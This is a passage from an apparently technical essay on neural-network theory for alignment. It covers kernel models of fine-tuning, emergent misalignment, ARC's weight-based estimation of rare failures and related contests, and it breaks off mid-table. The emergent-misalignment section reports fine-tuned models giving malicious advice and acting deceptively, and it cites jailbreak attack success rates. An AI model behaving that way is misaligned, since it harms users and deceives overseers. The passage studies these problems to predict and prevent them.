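The model turns two exponents, a and b, into predictions for time and width, but it doesn't explain where the exponents come from. Researchers can measure them on the data when the kernel is frozen, but a network that learns features changes its kernel during training, which changes both exponents. Simon and colleagues list several other proposed origins for the power laws, including the dimension of the data and the way networks pack many features into few neurons. The exponents may also depend on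 the architecture and the optimiser. Simon and colleagues cite recent progress by Cagnetta and others, but say that no framework can yet reliably derive the exponents in advance for realistic settings.

Developers therefore fit the exponents to smaller training runs. Dey and colleagues fitted theirs to three model sizes spanning a 256-fold range of compute, and used the fit only to interpolate between them. Such a curve can predict the loss very accurately without predicting a particular behaviour, because the loss is an average over all the text in the test set.

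### Features in language models

None of the calculations discussed so far has predicted a feature that researchers later found in a language model. The closest successes were on artificial tasks where the theorists had built in the feature themselves, such as the teacher's filter in the linear convolutional network.

To do the same for language, a theorist would need a mathematical description of text detailed enough to contain the feature, and a solvable theory of a transformer trained on it. Someone may have made such a prediction in little-known work, but it is not a recognised achievement of the field. The essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which revises its author's unfavourable opinion of infinite-width theory, still describes a theory of which features networks learn as "far from established". It presents muP as perhaps the only clear application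 of modern deep learning theory, and a reply to the essay adds that muP by itself is not relevant to safety.

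## Fine-tuning: small changes to a model that is already trained

How a language model changes during fine-tuning may be easier to predict than what it learns from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training that developers use, for example, to teach a model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The model already has its features by this point, so a researcher can measure them instead of deriving them from text, which no theory has done. The weights also tend to change only slightly, so an expansion in the size of that change might work even if no expansion could describe the original training.

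In the mean-field parameterisation, the exactly solved linear network has a kernel of 2√(1 + f²) when its output is f. Training from f = 0 to f = 1 raises the kernel by 41%, and a series around the untrained kernel diverges for outputs above 1. Fine-tuning the trained network from f = 1 to f = 1.1 raises the kernel by only 5%, from 2.828 to 2.973. A first-order estimate around the trained network gives 2.970.

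### Expanding around one trained model

Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ the weights at some later point. The linearised model is

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This model is linear in the weights but not in the input x, because the gradient still depends on everything the model learned in its original training.

One step of gradient descent on a training example u changes the weights by −ηχ∇f(u; θ₀), where η is the learning rate and χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error, χ is proportional to the remaining error. Inserting this change into the linearised model gives the effect on any other input o:

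Δf(o) = −ηχ Θ(o, u), with Θ(o, u) = ∇f(o; θ₀) · ∇f(u; θ₀).

Θ is the NTK measured on the actual model, called the empirical NTK. If Θ(o, u) is large and positive, training that raises the output at u will also raise it at o. Researchers can therefore use the formula to predict side effects before any fine-tuning.

The effects of fine-tuning can be predicted by expanding around one given model, with the distance the weights move as the small quantity instead of 1/n. Because the prediction is for that model, it avoids the usual worry that an average over networks is a poor guide to any one of them. However, most of the field theory can't be used here, because its recursions average over random initial weights, and a trained model's weights are far from random.

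Field theory still supplies the form of the next term. After the step on u, the kernel between o and another example v changes by

−ηχ [dΘ(o; u, v) + dΘ(v; u, o)],

where dΘ is the dNTK. Its average over random networks is zero, so a researcher would have to measure it on the model. A single value takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient, but N training examples require about N³ values. None of the language-model studies below calculates this term. They test the linear approximation, which is the starting point for a perturbative theory of fine-tuning but not yet the theory itself.

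### When fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and drew five random training sets for each. A prompt turned each task into filling in a blank. For instance, the model classified a film review by choosing "great" or "terrible" to complete a sentence after the review.

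Kernel regression with the empirical NTK reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent:

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
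| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Similar accuracy does not prove that fine-tuning follows the linear theory, so Malladi and colleagues added two tests. The linearised model had to achieve at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to be below 2. Eight tasks consistently passed all three tests. But the thresholds, which Malladi and colleagues chose by hand, are loose. A linearised model that misses nearly half of the improvement would pass, as would a kernel whose entries had more than doubled.

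The failures tended to occur when the prompt gave the model little idea of what to do. For the question-type task, the prompt was a single colon. When the experimenters removed the prompt from other tasks, the gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning grew from about 3 percentage points to as many as 16. They also proved that, in a very wide model, the kernel stays fixed if the model can already almost solve the task. This agrees with the chain of equations for trained networks, in which the kernel changes at a rate proportional to the remaining errors. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) presents a related result for sufficiently wide transformers.

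This condition limits the theorem's use for safety. The initial errors are small when fine-tuning only brings out what a model can already do, but they are large when fine-tuning trains a well-behaved model to do something it would otherwise avoid, and the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

The optimiser matters too. Malladi and colleagues derived a separate kernel for the early stage of training with Adam, a common optimiser. This kernel uses the signs of the gradients instead of their sizes. It performed well at classifying news by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam on that task did not follow the linear theory, apparently because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large.

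More recently, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep fine-tuning close to linear by penalising movement away from the starting weights. The models they used included RoBERTa-base, which is small by current standards. They trained only a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA, and compared the outputs with those of a linearised model. On film review sentiment, the strongest penalty cut the movement of the weights almost ninefold but reduced the gap between the outputs by only 39%, and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weak penalties widened the gap, although they raised accuracy slightly. The two models were trained separately, so the gap reflects more than the neglected terms of the expansion. Even so, the results show that keeping the weights close to their starting values does not guarantee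 that the outputs will change linearly.

### Which other answers a training example changes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapted the one-step formula to models that output probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a single token, a training step on example u changes the log-probabilities at another input o by approximately

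Δ log π(o) = −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u).

G(u) is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. K(o, u) is the empirical NTK of the scores, a matrix with an entry for each pair of tokens. A(o) converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. For longer answers, each step sums the contributions of the training tokens.

The formula implies that training on one answer also raises the probability of similar answers and lowers the rest, because probabilities must sum to one. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and, every 25 updates, measured the probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the questions. Rephrased versions of the correct answer became more likely at first, then less likely as the error on the training examples shrank and the downward pressure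 outweighed the upward effect. Random strings of words became less likely throughout. Correct answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, which may explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with facts that belong to another.

The formula also explains why training a model to avoid one answer can shift probability from other answers to the most likely one. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a training step pushes down the third. If the scores are the trainable weights and the learning rate is 1, the probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second answer loses about half its probability although the step did not target it, and the most likely answer gains everything the other two lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and observed it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model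 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Even the preferred answers became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63.

They used this explanation to design a remedy. The squeezing should be weaker if the rejected answers are more likely when DPO begins, so they first trained the model on both answers in each pair. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the standard way in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60%.

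The experiments are useful evidence, but they confirm only the directions of the changes in probability, not a quantitative forecast of their sizes. Calculating the kernel for these language models would have taken too much computation, so Ren and Sutherland inferred a lower bound on the kernel's size from the changes they observed.

Ren and Sutherland also avoid assuming a fixed kernel, which they think may be too strong an assumption for language models. They assume only that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) supports this, reporting that the kernel changes as language models are fine-tuned but keeps much the same directional structure. With squared error and full training, the final predictions would stay the same if only the kernel's overall size changed.

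But relative influence is not always stable. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) follows a network as it learns a hierarchy of categories. Examples of dogs help it learn about sparrows while it is separating animals from plants, then interfere when it starts to separate mammals from birds. A fixed kernel can't reproduce this reversal, because its entry for dogs and sparrows never changes sign. It could fail in the same way when fine-tuning teaches a new distinction.

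### Narrow bad data, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and others reported that language models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws unexpectedly gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Emergent misalignment is a good test for the linear theory because the training data and the misbehaviour look so different.

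The effect also occurs with other data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside those domains. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

The linear theory gives a simple recipe for a forecast. Choose a question, a harmful answer h and a harmless answer g. For small steps, one pass through the training data changes the log of the ratio between their probabilities by about

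η Σᵤ ∇[log π(h) − log π(g)] · ∇log π(u),

where the sum runs over the training examples u and all the gradients come from the model before fine-tuning. A large positive result would be a warning that the harmful answer is about to become more likely.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matching secure ones with the gradients of harmful answers from models that had developed emergent misalignment. If the gradients reveal the connection, the insecure examples should score higher on similarity. The table shows how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

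| Model supplying the gradients | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 |

Measuring these gradients in advance would therefore have given almost no warning. The Mistral result suggests that fine-tuning itself created the connection between insecure code and harmful answers, which would require the kernel to change.

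There are other possible explanations. Reddy and colleagues used gradients from only the last four blocks of each model and compressed them heavily, so they could have missed a connection elsewhere in the original model. An example's gradient depends on the model's current error on that example as well as on the kernel. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduces the error on that code in particular, which could change the scores even if the kernel stayed the same. The test also ranks examples against each other without estimating how much more likely a harmful answer will become.

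The same method worked better on a less surprising problem, which is that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless-looking data can also make a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how similar their gradients were to those of known unsafe answers. The gradients came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters that they had not fine-tuned. They removed the highest-scoring fifth of the examples and trained three other small models on the rest. Compared with training on all the data, this reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing a fifth of the data chosen by a language model that read the text had almost no effect.

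This is a forecast, since the scores came before the training that confirmed them. However, it predicted only which examples would be worth removing. When the experimenters removed 40% of the Llama model's training data, the attack succeeded slightly more often than with no filtering.

### Why the effects of examples do not simply add up

Scoring examples one at a time has a deeper limitation, which remains even if the kernel never changes. With squared error and a fixed kernel, full training again amounts to kernel regression, whose solution Rahimi Afzal and colleagues write as

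f(x) = k(x) (K + σI)⁻¹ y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training examples, K is the kernel among those examples, σ sets the strength of a penalty and y lists the targets, or the required changes if the model's output does not start at zero. The inverse matrix makes the effect of each example depend on all the others.

Suppose two training examples, a and b, have targets 1 and 0.2, outputs that start at zero and no penalty. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other. A third input x has a kernel value of 0.1 with a and 0.6 with b. Training on a alone raises the output at x by 0.1, and training on b alone raises it by 0.12, but training on both lowers it by 0.77. Learning a pulls the output at b towards 0.8, far above its target, so training has to lower it again, which also lowers the output at x.

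If x were a harmful answer, a developer who scored a and b separately would expect training on both to make x more likely, but it would actually make x less likely. With different numbers, two examples that each look safe could have a harmful effect together. The first small step of training on both raises the output at x, so the initial gradients can also give the wrong sign for the final effect. The linear theory can predict all of this, but only by solving for the whole dataset at once.

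### What would count as evidence of a changing kernel

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the narrow task before emergent misalignment appears, so stopping early usually avoids the problem while keeping over 90% of the task performance. A delay like this can occur without a changing kernel, because patterns with small eigenvalues take longer to learn even when the kernel is fixed. A harmful answer can also become steadily more likely for a long time before it is common enough to appear in a sample.

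*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) applies the stable-kernel approach directly to alignment, deriving a formula for how the probability of an aligned answer changes during fine-tuning. One prediction is that a model will relearn a behaviour faster if it learned it before, even after later training has removed all visible signs of it. In experiments on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including some with emergent misalignment, longer initial training led to faster relearning. A model that appears to have recovered may therefore be easy to corrupt again. But measuring the kernel and the other quantities in the formula would have taken too much computation, so the experiments again test only the direction of the effect.

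In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied which questions would draw the worst answers from a misaligned model. A simple statistical model based on the original model's internal activations on each question explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. But they fitted it to scores from the fine-tuned models, so a developer could not have used it before fine-tuning. They also mention that Springer and others predict alignment scores from the overlap between the directions of fine-tuning and the directions to which alignment is sensitive, which sounds closer to a real forecast.

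None of the studies described here used an unmodified model's kernel to forecast how often the model would misbehave after narrow fine-tuning. Researchers could test whether this is possible by fine-tuning the linearised model on insecure code and then asking it unrelated questions. If it misbehaved about as often as the real model, the original kernel would contain enough information for a forecast. If only the real model misbehaved, the change in the kernel would be essential to the misbehaviour, which would be a good reason to measure the dNTK between insecure code and harmful answers.

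## Predicting one given network from its weights

The studies of fine-tuning expanded around a single trained model but could use little field theory. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has shown that an expansion around a Gaussian can also predict the average behaviour of a single network from its weights. So far the method works well only for untrained networks. It is still the closest existing link between these expansions and an alignment goal, because ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen.

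### The task

Wu and colleagues at ARC consider a fully connected ReLU network with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of width n. They draw every weight from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, the critical value for ReLU, and then fix the weights. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs whose n entries are independent standard Gaussians.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. Its mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N, so 10,000 inputs give a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. Wu and colleagues try to reach the same accuracy with less computation and without running the network on any input.

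This average is for one network, whereas most of the physics literature averages over random weights. The algorithm uses the network's actual weights, so its answer differs for each network. Wu and colleagues average over networks only afterwards, to measure the size of the errors.

### One layer, with numbers

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by their cumulants over random inputs, up to a chosen order K. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input, updates them at each weight matrix and nonlinearity, and returns the means at the output.

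Take K = 2 and a tiny network with two inputs, whose first two neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

The weight matrix is the easy part, because the cumulants of a weighted sum can be calculated exactly from the cumulants of its terms. The two preactivations each have mean 0 and variance 1, with covariance 0.6.

At the ReLU, the algorithm treats the preactivations as jointly Gaussian. Each neuron's output then has a mean of 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and an average square of ½, so its variance is 0.341. The mean and average square are one-dimensional integrals, which the algorithm solves exactly.

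For the covariance it uses a Hermite expansion, which writes φ as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian. When both neurons have mean 0 and variance 1, this gives

Cov[φ(h₁), φ(h₂)] = a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ²/2 + a₃²ρ³/6 + …,

where ρ is the covariance of the preactivations and aₖ is the average of the kth derivative of φ. For ReLU, a₁ is the probability that the neuron is active, here ½, and a₂ is the Gaussian density at zero, 0.399. The first term is 0.150 and the second is 0.029. Together they nearly reach the exact answer of 0.180, but with K = 2 the algorithm keeps only the first.

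Each term corresponds to a diagram in which k lines join the two neurons. At higher K, a single link can join three or more points, and such a link represents a cumulant of that order. The algorithm adds up the connected diagrams needed for the chosen accuracy. These diagrams have the same purpose as those for random networks, but here the randomness comes from the inputs.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes g = φ(h₁) − 0.5φ(h₂) and applies a ReLU to the result. The table shows the calculation through to that neuron's output.

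| Quantity | Estimate with K = 2 | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of φ(h₁) and of φ(h₂) | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Variance of φ(h₁) and of φ(h₂) | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Covariance of φ(h₁) and φ(h₂) | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| Mean of g | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Variance of g | 0.276 | 0.246 |
| Mean of φ(g) | 0.324 | 0.261 |

The estimated means after the first ReLU are exact, because the first preactivations are Gaussian. The estimated mean after the second ReLU is 24% too high. Using the exact covariance would lower the estimate only to 0.314, so most of the error comes from treating g as Gaussian. g is exactly zero for 35% of inputs, which is impossible for a Gaussian variable.

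The method works much better on a wide network. With a width of 1,000, g would be a sum of 1,000 terms instead of two, so it would be much closer to a Gaussian. The covariance between two different neurons also shrinks, typically to order 1/√n, which makes the neglected ρ² term small.

The variances need separate treatment because a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width. Keeping only the first term of the series would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, however wide the network. At higher K the same problem arises whenever a neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, so the algorithm calculates those cumulants more accurately. For odd K it also tracks one extra number from the next order. When Wu and colleagues removed these refinements, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

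### How much computation it saves

When K = 2, passing a covariance matrix through a layer takes on the order of n³ operations, while running the network on one input takes on the order of n² per layer. The whole calculation therefore takes about as much computation as running the network on a few times n inputs, or roughly 900 at width 256. Sampling would need on the order of n² inputs to match the calculation's squared error, which shrinks as 1/n².

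Smaller errors require higher K, and the number of cumulants grows quickly with order, from about n³ at third order to n⁴ at fourth. Wu and colleagues compress the highest-order cumulants in what they call the factorised version. They prove that, at fixed depth and for small enough errors, this version needs less computation than sampling by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they believe it extends to others such as ReLU.

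Such a theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width, so they also tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network as the ground truth. With two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four layers, the factor was between 10 and 100 for most settings, and in some cases the algorithm reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With eight layers, it began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Networks with GeLU and tanh gave similar results.

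These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the algorithm often does worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously tried to optimise. Unoptimised code is understandable in a research prototype, but the dependence on depth is a more basic problem.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single output, is at most

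c_K (L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. The ratio of depth to width thus seems to control the expansion for one network, as it does for averages over networks. In tests with up to 12 layers, the error grew roughly as L^K, as the conjecture implies. A sampling estimate has no such problem, since its relative error depends only on the number of samples. At small widths, increasing K can even make the estimate worse, just as higher orders failed to rescue the 1/n series outside its range.

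### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

ARC cares more about rare outputs than typical ones. To study rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 if the preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the preactivation exceeds 3, which stands in for the probability of a failure.

They used K = 3 on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and gave sampling a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 inputs. If the true probability is a hundred times lower than 1/5,695, or about 1.8 in a million, 99% of sampling runs contain no failure and return an estimate of zero, while the remaining 1% return an estimate about a hundred times too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% at such probabilities, and it beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000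 times lower than 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

Third-order cumulants matter because a slight asymmetry that hardly affects the average can greatly affect the tail. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. Giving the distribution a skewness of 0.1 adds, to first order, (0.1/6)(3² − 1) times the Gaussian density at 3, which raises the probability by 44%. At a threshold of 5, the same formula triples the probability. The correction is then twice as large as the Gaussian probability, too large for the formula to be trusted, which helps explain why the method eventually fails for very rare events.

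Wu and colleagues also measured the mean, variance and third cumulant by sampling and extrapolated from them to the tail. This was more accurate than extrapolating from the mean and variance alone, but less accurate than cumulant propagation. Computing the third cumulants from the weights was therefore more accurate than measuring them with the same amount of computation.

The extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues already works on language models, but it needs a sample of queries in which some come measurably closer to failure than others. In principle, a method that reads the weights would not need such a sample. ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in language models. Jacob Hilton reports in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods using the models' internals also beat naive sampling there. The group has since moved to random networks, where it can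 prove more.

### Training on the estimate

Cumulant propagation's estimate is differentiable with respect to the weights, so a developer could train a network by gradient descent on the estimated average loss instead of the loss on a batch of examples. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training.

Predicting a network's behavior from its weights could matter for safety because ordinary training learns only from the inputs it samples. Suppose one input in ten million leads to disaster. A training run that samples a million inputs has about a 90% chance of never including such an input, in which case the disaster has no influence on the weights. An estimate calculated from the weights could include the disaster's probability from the start, so training could reduce that probability without sampling an input that leads to disaster.

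The demonstration so far is modest. Wu and colleagues trained a "student" network with hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They estimated the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs with K = 2, and took 256 gradient steps to reduce it. For comparison, they also trained the student in the ordinary way on batches of 36 inputs, which took about as much computation per step. Mechanistic training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

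They suggest two reasons. First, the student stops being a random network as soon as training begins, so the error guarantees no longer apply. Second, a batch of samples gives a noisy estimate that is right on average, so errors from different steps partly cancel, whereas the mechanistic estimate has no noise but a systematic error that can push the weights in the same direction at every step.

The method also faces a practical obstacle because it needs a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a Gaussian, and a formula for the loss. Board games and simulated environments may provide these, but nobody can write a formula for the distribution of text that a language model will receive. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs known only through examples among the main open problems.

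### A public contest on deeper networks

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran a contest to improve on these algorithms. ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling. Each program received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the last layer's average activations within a compute limit. According to AIcrowd, the score was the squared error of these estimates, reduced if the program used less compute than the limit allowed.

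For Phase 1, the organisers chose networks of width 256 with 32 layers, and set a budget large enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. The depth-to-width ratio was 0.125, eight times that of the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had done well. If the error grows as conjectured, this raises the squared error by a factor of 64 for K = 2 and by a factor of 512 for K = 3, which is enough to cancel a hundredfold advantage.

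The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The most detailed account is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an entrant's survey of the write-ups that competitors posted on the contest forum. Its first version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites measurements in which the gain from third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. With K = 4, the calculation ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

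These are some of the mean squared errors on the public test networks, though the entries used different shares of the budget:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| An improved form of cumulant propagation | 26.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Most accurate sampling-based method with a write-up | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Top of the public leaderboard, method unpublished | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so the successful entrants could average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, which were spread very evenly and arranged in opposite pairs. They also saved computation by skipping neurons that were almost never active.

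Cumulants still helped as a supplement. One team calculated the averages at the ninth layer analytically and used their difference from the sample averages to correct the final estimate, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%. The same team built the improved cumulant method in the table, which represents the fourth-order cumulants much more compactly. At depth 32, its squared error was 77% lower than that of ordinary third-order propagation, but about eight times higher than that of the evenly spread directions on the same networks.

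The size of the compute budget also favoured sampling. In a separate comparison, jamesrahenry allowed only enough computation for 512 samples at width 256, and a simple analytic method roughly tied with plain sampling at depth 32. Sampling keeps improving as the budget grows, whereas an analytic method with fixed K has an error that more computation does not remove. Reducing that error requires a higher K, which required too much computation at this depth.

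The survey covers only what entrants chose to publish. One entrant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, and nearly all of those had no write-up. The method at the top of the public leaderboard is also unknown, so it is premature to conclude that sampling is the best approach even for these networks. But no published method in the contest confirmed ARC's expectation at this depth.

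For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. The depth-to-width ratio, L/n, became 1/64, the same as in the four-layer, width-256 networks where cumulant propagation had beaten sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. We should therefore expect cumulant propagation to do much better than in Phase 1, although greater depth also increases the compute that the factorised version needs relative to sampling. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, but the organisers do not appear to have published the final results by early December. A win for cumulant methods would be good evidence that L/n determines which approach works.

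### Why trained networks are harder

In a wide random network, cumulants that link many different neurons are small, so the algorithm can ignore them, but training can make a few of them large. The Alignment Research Center gives this as the main reason the current algorithm would not work on trained networks.

For example, suppose that ten neurons each take the value +1 or −1. The first nine are independent and equally likely to take either value, and the tenth is their product, or parity. Any nine of the ten are independent, so every cumulant that links fewer than ten different neurons is zero. An algorithm that tracks only these cumulants would treat all ten neurons as independent and put the probability that they all equal +1 at 1 in 1,024. The true probability is 1 in 512, because the tenth neuron is +1 whenever the other nine are.

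If a dangerous output depended on this event, the estimate would be too low by a factor of two, and with a more elaborate pattern the error could be far larger. Raising K to 10 would solve the problem in theory, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, too many for any computer to track. Tracking only the set that matters would be easy if that set were known.

ARC proposes to supply this information as "advice", an extra input specifying which higher-order cumulants the algorithm should track. Training builds up structure gradually, so the advice could start empty for the randomly initialized network and change a little with each gradient step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and updating the advice as the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much more difficult.

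The advice could also be a new probability distribution for the weights. The current algorithm treats the weights as independent Gaussian draws. If researchers could find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw, the algorithm might handle the structure explicitly and treat the rest as noise. ARC doubts that this will work exactly as stated. For example, a network might start by computing a scrambled function of its own weights, and a simple description of the weights would not necessarily give a simple description of the result.

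Low-order cumulants can still be useful once training begins. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and others (2022), who trained small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits by propagating the means and covariances of each class. This works when means and covariances carry most of the relevant information. A rare failure may well depend on an unusual combination of features, where this kind of approximation is least reliable.

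ARC's confidence that suitable advice exists rests on a conjecture that Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) call the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling*. Roughly, the conjecture is that a method that reasons from the structure of the computation can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well, if it also has information about how training selected the weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategy, without having them play.

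Most of the evidence for the principle comes from problems without learned structure. ARC has found competitive estimators for random networks and for problems such as counting the solutions of random logic puzzles. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compare these other problems to untrained rather than trained networks in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Neyman and colleagues also describe some progress on trained two-layer networks.

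A stronger version of the conjecture has failed. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N with the number of samples N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC hoped that some structural method would always have a finite sum, which would make it slightly but strictly better than sampling. In December 2026, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model and verified with the proof checker Lean. Such an improvement is therefore not always possible, although they had achieved it for several specific problems.

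The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires a method to match sampling. Hilton and colleagues regard it as only a small setback for ARC's programme, but it leaves "mechanistic" without a formal definition. If strict improvement over sampling had always been possible, ARC could have asked AI systems to search for any estimator that achieved it, and some of those might have been mechanistic. Without such a test, people still have to judge whether a proposed method reasons from a network's structure.

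## Proposals to use these methods in alignment

ARC wants to estimate the probability of a failure directly from a model's weights. Most other proposals to use field theory in alignment apply it to interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally. Their proponents hope that physics can help researchers decide what to look for inside a network and how much of it they can safely ignore.

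### Effective features as units of interpretation

Jennifer Lin, writing as jylin04, made an early proposal in the 2022 summary that started the dispute about parameterisation. Lin observed that interpretability researchers had mostly studied individual neurons, although a neuron need not correspond to any one meaningful property of the data. Lin thought the effective features in Roberts and Yaida's formula, which adapt to the data, might be more natural units to interpret. As a first experiment, Lin suggested finding the inputs that activate each effective feature most strongly, as others had done for neurons.

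Lin also pointed out the main difficulty, which is that a network has as many effective features as weights. GPT-3 has about 175 billion weights but fewer than five million neurons in its feed-forward layers, so interpreting effective features instead of neurons would mean interpreting over 30,000 times as many things. Lin therefore proposed starting with a tiny model or looking for a small subset of features that matters.

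One way to shorten the list is to examine the kernel's eigenvectors. Effective features influence predictions only through the kernel. For a network with one output, the kernel on N training examples has only N independent eigenvectors, so there are at most N patterns to examine, however many weights the network has. But an eigenvector need not match anything a person would recognise. When several eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. This happens in modular addition, where the kernel averaged over random networks has the same eigenvalue for every frequency.

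Lin also argued that understanding a trained network might involve first working out the "programming language" of its architecture and learning algorithm, and then reading the "program" that a particular training run produced in it. Most interpretability research studies programs, while Roberts and Yaida's theory covers a whole class of networks and so might reveal the language. This seems a better reason to be interested in the theory than the list of features, but a developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know about the program.

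### What renormalisation does

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which Lin also co-authored, proposes a broader programme of basing interpretability on renormalisation. Physicists use this method to discard fine detail while keeping track of its effects on larger scales.

A standard example is a long chain of tiny magnets called spins, each with the value +1 or −1. Neighbours tend to agree, with a correlation of 0.9. A weak magnetic field also favours +1, so that a spin on its own would have an average value of 0.001. One step of renormalisation averages over every second spin and describes only the spins that remain. These form a chain of the same kind, but with a different correlation and a different field:

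| Steps | Share of spins kept | Correlation between neighbours | Strength of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
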